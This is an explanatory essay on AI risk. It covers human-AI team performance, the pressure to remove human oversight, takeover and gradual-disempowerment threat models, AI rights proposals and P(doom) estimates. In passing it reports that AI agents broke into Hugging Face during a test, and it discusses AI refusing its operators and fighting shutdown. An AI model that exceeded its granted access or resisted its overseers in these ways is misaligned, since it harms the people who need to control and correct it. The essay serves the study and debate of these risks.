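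Later tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* recounts how two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one in 2005. They knew which questions to ask their machines and when to overrule them. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer playing alone. Around the same time, Arno Nickel, a German correspondence chess grandmaster, won two games and drew one against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer, in a match that lasted many months.

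According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner mostly decided which program to trust when two disagreed, and usually didn't supply better moves. As the programs improved, that decision stopped being worth a human's time. Choosing between programs became useful again once there were strong ones built on quite different principles, but by 2024 another program was making the choice.

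Nobody knows exactly when human players stopped improving on the computer's play, partly because organisers stopped holding the tournaments. One common estimate is that teams kept an advantage over computers alone for about ten years in chess and at most one in Go. Top correspondence chess players still use computers and choose their own moves, but nearly all their games now end in draws, so a person has little room to show any advantage.

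The weaker partner may still have been able to contribute. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) paired a program that imitates human players with a much stronger one and studied how to choose between their moves. A chooser that always picked the better move would have gained a lot from the weaker program. But an expert could identify only a small share of the cases where the weaker program's move was better, and a network trained to find them identified more.

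### What experiments on teams have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. All of them came out between 2020 and mid-2023. For an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read the studies, which came to 420 papers. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread:

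| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average the stronger partner did better alone than the team did. In the 2024 data, teams outperformed the stronger partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human, but did worse by 0.54 when it was the AI.

In one experiment, a human-AI team beat the AI alone at one task but not at another, even though the software and the AI's accuracy were the same for both. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the team 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people were right only 55 percent and the team 69 percent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI.

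If the two partners' mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about 48 percent of the hotel reviews, and the AI is right in about 69 percent of those disagreements. The team therefore beats the AI alone only if the person picks the right side in more than 69 percent of them. The team's score implies that people managed about 60 percent. Perfect judgement about which partner to trust would have raised the team's score to 88 percent, so the human's own answers could still have helped a good deal.

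If the AI improves to 99 percent accuracy and the person doesn't change, the person must pick the right answer in almost 99 percent of disagreements to avoid making the team less accurate than the AI alone. Even perfect judgement would add only about half a percentage point.

Some evidence is more hopeful. The 2026 update found better results where humans and AI handled different parts of a task, but in more than 95 percent of the systems in the earlier review, a person just made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 2024 data, found that teams tended to do better when people were told afterwards whether they had been right, which most experiments didn't do. Better-designed teams would probably last longer than the averages suggest.

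But these remedies work best while the human is still better at something. The 2026 update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and because publication takes time, few could have used this year's models. Only 171 of its 1,955 results compare the team with AI working alone. As AI improves, adding a person will probably lower the score on more tasks.

### Why competition removes the human

A company could still keep people involved, but it would have to pay for them. Suppose a person's check of an AI's decision costs $5 and prevents any mistake, and that a mistake costs the company $1,000. If the AI errs once in 100 decisions, each check saves $10 on average and is worth paying for. If it errs once in 1,000, each check saves $1 on average, and a rival that stops checking can charge less. Checks also take time, which matters more when competitors make decisions in seconds.

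But the company counts only its own losses. If one mistake in a million would do enormous damage to other people, the check may be well worth its price to society but not to the company.

People can also watch for an AI that is pursuing the wrong goal. The experiments don't measure this benefit, because they count correct answers from an AI that is trying to give them. Such oversight might prevent a disaster even if it never raises the score. Competition gives companies little reason to pay for it unless customers, insurers or the law require it, so whether people stay involved depends largely on institutions.

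### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think that institutions can handle AI. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but were nothing like a separate species. They mean the comparison as a description of AI today, a forecast for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

The forecast rests on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion, which a review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to rely on the tool is diffusion. Diffusion takes longest because people have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around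 a single steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, which would give regulators time to learn from early mistakes.

They expect that during that time, more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI systems. They distinguish intelligence from power, because what even a very clever system can do depends on the access people give it. Engineers already have ways to limit access, monitor machines and halt them automatically. They also doubt that competition always rewards careless companies. Uber and Cruise both gave up developing driverless taxis after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo stayed in business.

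For the remaining dangers, they recommend resilience, meaning defences that let society absorb an attack or accident whoever caused it. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a single leak would end that control and the people who held it might abuse their position.

daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises a later guide to the original essay, which responds to people who point to how fast the public took up chatbots. According to the later guide, anyone can open a chatbot in a minute, but building it into the work of a hospital or a court is slow. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a long rebuttal, oliviahelens (2026) suspects that the original essay is popular because people would like it to be true. People probably would like that, but this isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

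A better objection is that the three stages hardly delay AI companies, because each company invents the model, builds the tools and adopts them itself. By September Claude was writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's codebase, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). AI can therefore speed up AI research while hospitals are still deciding what to buy. Slow diffusion protects the wider economy far better than it protects against an intelligence explosion inside a company.

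The distinction between intelligence and power also assumes that a system has only the access people give it. That assumption failed in the break-in at Hugging Face, and a superintelligence would be much harder to confine than OpenAI's agents were.

### Hanson's case for law over shared values

Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what future machines will want. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, his Overcoming Bias reply to Chalmers's 2010 paper, he argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties already let humans live safely among millions of strangers whose values they don't share or even know. He thinks others need to resemble us only enough to use these methods.

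He had already compared the age of superhuman robots to choosing a country to retire in, in a 2009 post. The Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias: Prefer Law To Values* quotes the comparison. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. If the robots kept peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, people's savings could buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

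The argument depends mainly on humans and robots living under "the same law." A robot that helped to rob humans would weaken the rules that protected its own property from stronger robots, so even a selfish robot would have a reason to leave human savings alone.

Chalmers replied in 2012 that a party much stronger than us would have little reason to keep our laws. Law works between people partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. A superintelligence that valued the law for its own sake might keep it anyway, but its obedience would then depend on its values, which Hanson had hoped not to rely on.

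Hanson can answer that many machines, none stronger than the rest combined, would still need law among themselves. History suggests that they could have such law without extending its protection to humans. Settlers in the United States strictly enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from Native Americans. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that the tribes had only a right to occupy their land and could not sell it to private buyers. Taking tribal land did not make the settlers' own farms less secure, because everyone could see which group a person belonged to. Machines could tell humans apart from machines just as easily. Retirees are also safer than humans would be, since most of their neighbours expect to grow old themselves.

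### Giving AI a stake in peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept that AI systems able to carry out long-term plans will probably have goals people don't share. They propose giving AI legal rights to keep the two sides from fighting.

Without rights, they argue, humans and AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by attacking although both would be better off at peace. Suppose the results are as follows, with the human side's first:

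| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 4 by attacking it, for example by switching it off or rewriting its goals, and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans therefore do better by attacking in both cases. The same is true for the AI, so both sides attack and end up with 1.

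A promise never to switch an AI off wouldn't help much, because the AI would have no reason to believe it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights they need to do business, namely to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. Each small bargain benefits both sides as soon as they keep it, and a long series of them makes peace more valuable. If trade adds 2 to each side's result, peace becomes worth 5 to each, more than the 4 either would get by attacking a peaceful partner. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

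The proposal's weakness is that AI gains less from human work as it gets better at everything humans do, for the same reasons that limit the argument from trade. If its gain shrinks to 0.5, peace is worth 3.5 to the AI, while attack is still worth 4. The proposal could help with AI of roughly human ability, which still needs people, and that may be when trust matters most. But it would have to produce a more durable basis for peace before AI stopped needing us.

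In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Simon Friederich argues against the usual goal of building AI that always does what its operators want. Even if such an AI worked perfectly, he says, it would give its operators so much power that someone would eventually abuse it. He suggests that democracies, if they allow AI this powerful at all, should develop it over many generations, aiming for a "symbiosis" in which AI lives alongside society without simply obeying whoever runs it. He offers only tentative ideas of what that would look like, and an AI that may refuse its operators is safe only if it refuses for good reasons. Symbiosis therefore makes alignment more important, and it requires AI to arrive slowly.

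### Gradual disempowerment

All these proposals assume that human institutions will go on serving humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions do so now partly because of elections and consumer choice, but also, less visibly, because they need people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices, serve in its army and obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. Companies need workers, and they need customers, who mostly get their money by working.

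If AI does the work, collects the information and guards the streets, those needs disappear. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxes and tend to listen less to their citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. An AI-run economy could put every government in that position, and automated police could stop protests before they began.

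This can happen even if no AI rebels and each system does exactly what its owner asks. Companies hand over more decisions to AI because their rivals do, and governments do so because they fear other governments. People also stop learning skills that machines will soon have, which makes the next handover easier. Alignment in the usual sense doesn't solve the problem, because the whole arrangement of companies, states and culture drifts away from human interests even if no single AI does.

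The obvious remedies for a peaceful loss of human control can make it worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems carry a similar risk, since systems that can own and invest could end up with most of the wealth. Those rights might prevent a war but also speed up a peaceful loss of control.

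People might remain comfortable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the case where humans grow richer but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

One objection is that Norway has both a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. This may be because the democracy came first, and Norway also still needs its workers. Another is that democracies pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, though those people vote and have working relatives. Both cases show that law and habit can protect some people an institution doesn't need, but not that they would protect a whole population it doesn't need.

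*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is doubtful because voters who were losing their livelihoods would have strong reason to interrupt that progress. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that even human-level AI would not lead to a bureaucracy without humans. Well-aligned AI could also help citizens as well as governments, by explaining a complicated law or warning people that a policy would take away their influence.

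Kulveit and colleagues show how institutions could stop serving people without any takeover, but not how likely this is. Much depends on whether people object while governments still need them.

### The dispute of November 2026

Some people who build AI have stopped expecting humans to stay in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who sees no alternative to rule by an AI that he hopes will be benevolent. He doesn't want this, but he is more afraid that everyone will die. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026), head of strategic futures at OpenAI, uses the title phrase for this expectation. He speaks for himself, not the company, and he detests the idea.

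The argument became public on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman had recently spoken against any such handover.

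Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI must answer to democratic processes, even if that reduces efficiency, and that the Axios article had confused governing a society with finishing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by the story. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

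People who favour handing decisions to AI often use the example of driverless cars. Once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, they argue, more people will die if humans insist on driving. This is a strong argument for cars but a weaker one for government. Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, anyone can count them, and a government that changes its mind can take the cars off the road. People agree less about what a good government would achieve, and if they hand over governing itself, they may also give up the power to take it back.

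Amodei's distinction is sound for any single decision, but it doesn't answer the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues. An AI that decides one application for housing benefit is completing a task, but an AI that decides all the applications, drafts the rules and advises the minister on whether they are working is in effect governing, although nobody voted to let it. Amodei's competitors have the same problem, because their products also take over one task after another.

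Ball thinks the believers in a handover have misjudged its speed. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a Harvard lecture that someone from that camp who had heard about today's AI five or ten years ago would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. Healthy employment figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but they fit equally well with a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

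Ball said he would change his mind if companies run entirely by AI began to beat companies run by people. That would be good evidence, but it would come late. By then the winning companies would have the money to resist new rules, and the people who wanted those rules would already be losing influence.

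## What the probabilities mean and how they are made

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, because no such catastrophe has happened and so there is no past rate to calculate it from, as there is for airline accidents. Someone whose P(doom) is 10 percent considers the catastrophe about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten.

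In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and gave his own probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that people inside a lab can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders heard it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The outsiders have a point, because a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is alarming even when it is only a safety chief's best guess.

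### Different questions under one name

Public statements about the danger often concern different events and different periods:

| Person | Probability | Event | Period given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none |
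| Marcus Williams | 70% | extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | three years |
| Paul Christiano | "high risk" | AI takeover | three years |
| Yann LeCun | "zero concerns" | human extinction | none |

Axios gives the figures for Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the figure for Williams, a researcher at OpenAI. Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, was speaking in Toronto in November, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

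Hubinger's figure covers only ten years and Irving's has no time limit, so the two could agree about the long run even though Irving's figure is about five times as high. Amodei's estimate covers more than extinction. He had earlier given a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a statement that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes. Many disasters with survivors would fit that description.

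One person can also give different figures for different outcomes. In 2023 Christiano gave about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow permanently ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his 46 percent beside other people's estimates, though it warns that these people define doom differently.

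Williams's 70 percent assumes that there is no slowdown. If he thought a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would remove the danger completely, the same 70 percent would imply an overall probability of 35 percent.

Time frames also change when estimates are repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but The Irish Times headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened this to less than five years. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which argues that no data support such numbers, did the same. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the decade, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4 percent.

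Hinton's estimate already reflects other people's views. In 2024 he said his own impression was that the danger was above 50 percent, but that he lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 percent after allowing for what others think. Averaging his estimate with those of the colleagues he deferred to therefore counts their opinions twice.

Describing the risk in words instead of numbers doesn't make estimates clearer. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, two months before he spoke of a "high risk". He may have become more worried, or he may have chosen a different adjective. Carlsmith gave numbers partly because a phrase like "significant risk" is vague.

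### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith worked out his estimate step by step, so other people can see where they disagree with him. His six premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
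| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

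The probabilities are judgments, and he gave reasons for them. He put premise 3 at only 40 percent because training strongly against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot, even if a completely safe system is very hard to build. He expected smaller accidents to warn people before premise 4 came true. He also thought a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was very far from the loss of all human power.

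By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. AI has improved a lot since then. Anyone who now treats premises 1 and 2 as certain, and keeps his original probabilities for the other four, gets 9.9 percent.

Multiplying six probabilities makes the result very sensitive to each of them. Six premises at 50 percent each give 1.6 percent, and six at 90 percent each give 53 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

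Some critics think that a long chain of premises makes the danger look too small, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise more than about 90 percent, so the overall probability falls each time someone splits a premise in two. Twelve premises at 90 percent each give an overall probability of 28 percent. When judging a later premise, people also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, many of today's reasons for confidence would have failed, and premise 5 should look more likely than it does now.

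The same reluctance exaggerates the danger when the list is of things that must go right. Someone who thinks survival requires six successes and gives each a 90 percent chance ends up with a 47 percent chance of disaster.

Carlsmith tested his estimate by reducing the argument to three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. He again got about 5 percent, though he admits he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also warns that a short argument can make the danger look too large, because it may hide several steps that all have to be true.

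Another complaint is that the chain leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith agrees, and calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds. He would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking AI that don't fit the premises exactly. Even then, the total leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power, and the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. So both complaints are reasons to raise his number. He also gives two reasons it may be too high. Detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

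### Expert panels and surveys

A group's median depends less on one person's mood but heavily on who is in the group and what they are asked. Among recent panels, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives the most information about the size of the danger. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). One question concerned a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

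| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is not the chance of extinction, because a catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity, more than 800 million people, would leave 90 percent who might recover. The answers also show that two people can agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be but give very different overall figures because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15 percent by 2100, so AI accounts for most of the danger they expect.

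*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about a wider range of harms, divided into 24 kinds of risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after seeing others' reasoning. Each expert chose three main concerns for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 26.8 percent, followed by concentration of power with 23.5 percent.

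*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. The survey asked an open question about what worried them most, and the survey team concluded that existential danger was not their main concern. The answers are useful evidence of researchers' priorities, but they don't show how likely researchers think an existential catastrophe is. A researcher could think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity this century and still worry more about a cyberattack they expect next year.

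The best-known older survey is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median probability given for human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years was 5 percent. The mean was 14.4 percent, much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high answers. AI Impacts also asked the question without a time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who got that version gave the same median, 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent.

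A third version named the cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median rose to 10 percent. The medians are inconsistent as probabilities, since AI can't be more likely to cause a catastrophe in one particular way than in any way at all. Different researchers answered each version, but the most likely explanation is that mentioning a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such wording effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

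Another weakness is that people choose whether to take part. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already expect doom. If many sceptics also declined, the survey's figures are too high.

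More strongly self-selected groups give much higher answers. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave a mean of 50.5 percent in response to a question very similar to the one AI Impacts had asked. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They know the arguments better than most AI researchers do, but many of them entered the field because the arguments had convinced them.

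Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave one of the lower estimates. In March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 of those percentage points, according to a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their agreement on about 10 percent is weak evidence of the actual risk, because the models were probably all trained on the same published polls.

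### Superforecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tried to get past first impressions. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. These were the median answers about AI by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
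|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Months of discussion did little to close the gap, and later studies have tried to find out why. Nobody can check these forecasts before 2100, but we can already check some of the two groups' forecasts of AI progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

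Newer forecasts have had the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous mathematical problems with a prize of a million dollars each. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81 percent or more, and another quarter at around 30 percent or less. The problems include the Navier–Stokes problem, to which OpenAI released a solution in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved that November.

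The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey on how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to both year-end forecasts.

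The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. On a ten-level scale of how important AI will be by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their forecasts by 0.39 levels on average, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. The median superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability in 2028, while the median expert expects this in 2030.

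Despite these mistakes, the superforecasters could still be right about extinction, because people may stay in control of AI even if it is better at mathematics than the forecasters expected. But if some of their confidence came from expecting slow progress, they now have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk. The experts on the 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would.

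### Can policy rest on such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They consider three ways of estimating a risk. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of what AI will do to society. The third is personal judgment, which they think only expresses a feeling as a number.

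A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't solve this, because mistakes about very unlikely events barely affect the usual scores. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to events that really have a 0.1 percent chance. The forecasts are ten times too high, but this worsens the forecaster's average score by only about 0.00008. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on ordinary political and economic questions, where such errors would hardly show.

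Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject, and that those who disagree with a private hunch about extinction have nothing to examine. This objection is stronger against Hubinger's figure, as he stated it, than against Carlsmith's, because a critic can go through Carlsmith's premises one at a time and say which number is wrong.

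Irving writes that his 50 percent isn't meant to be precise and that he uses it to show that several fundamental debates are still open. But uncertainty alone doesn't lead to 50 percent. Someone who had no idea whether to expect extinction, permanent loss of control or a good future might give each a one-third probability. Irving therefore needs to support his figure with his other reasons, about what AI could do and what it would want.

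In defense of these estimates, Carlsmith points out that people's actions often express a bet about the future even when they make no forecast. A government that lets companies keep building more powerful AI is acting as though the danger were small enough to accept, whether or not anyone has estimated it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no objective probability is available but argues that expert estimates still help in setting priorities.

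The reply is correct, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend acting. The defences they favour against attacks and accidents would be worth having whether the chance of extinction were 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The quality of the estimates matters far more for a measure that only a large danger would justify, such as halting the development of more powerful AI.

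A government may only need to know whether the danger is above the level it is willing to accept, not the exact figure, and people set that level differently. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a 2026 survey of people who work on American national security. Of those who answered, 61 percent thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in the technology.

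## How much risk would be worth taking?

Two people can agree on everything AI is likely to do, including a 10 percent chance that it causes human extinction, and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence. Optimism and caution are partly views about what to do, which depend on whose lives a person counts and how much risk they would accept for a better life.

### Counting one person's years

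Suppose someone expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence, 1,000 more with a safe one, and none if it causes extinction. If x is the chance of extinction, building it gives them (1 − x) × 1,000 years on average. That is more than 40 if x is below 96 percent. They can expect 900 years at 10 percent and 500 at Irving's figure of 50 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,000-year figure. If a safe superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

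Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes nearly the same calculation. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and at that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence could lower everyone's risk to that level, building it now would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97 percent. Bostrom compares building it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as is common, because everyone already faces death, and 170,000 people die each day.

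A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year of waiting, while safety research cuts the risk from AI by a fixed percentage of what remains. Roughly, they should wait as long as another year removes more risk than it adds. With a starting risk of 50 percent, his formula gives these results:

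| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The waits lengthen somewhat when Bostrom also accounts for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

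He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. So he suggests building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His model is weak in that it puts all the danger at the launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided to release anything, so a pause before release helps only if people can confine the system.

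### Counting future generations

Now suppose humanity could last another million years. Delaying superintelligence by ten years loses at most ten of those years of better life, or 0.001 percent of the total. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9, it saves 1 percent of the total on average, a thousand times what it loses. So the person who wanted to build at once and the person who wants to wait may have the same P(doom).

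Bostrom used this argument in 2003 for a future lasting billions of years, and found that reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. His 2014 book also made existential risk the priority. But even in 2003 he noted that someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, and his new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that side of the question. In the forum version, he says he had planned to cover the other side too but left it out because of length. When a reader there objected that people would quote the paper as a case for speed, he answered that he would not defend its point of view as the correct one overall.

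Concern for future generations does not justify every delay. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, waiting ten years adds about a 1 percent chance of extinction, which cancels the gain in the example. A superintelligence might also have reduced those dangers. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

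### What more money is worth

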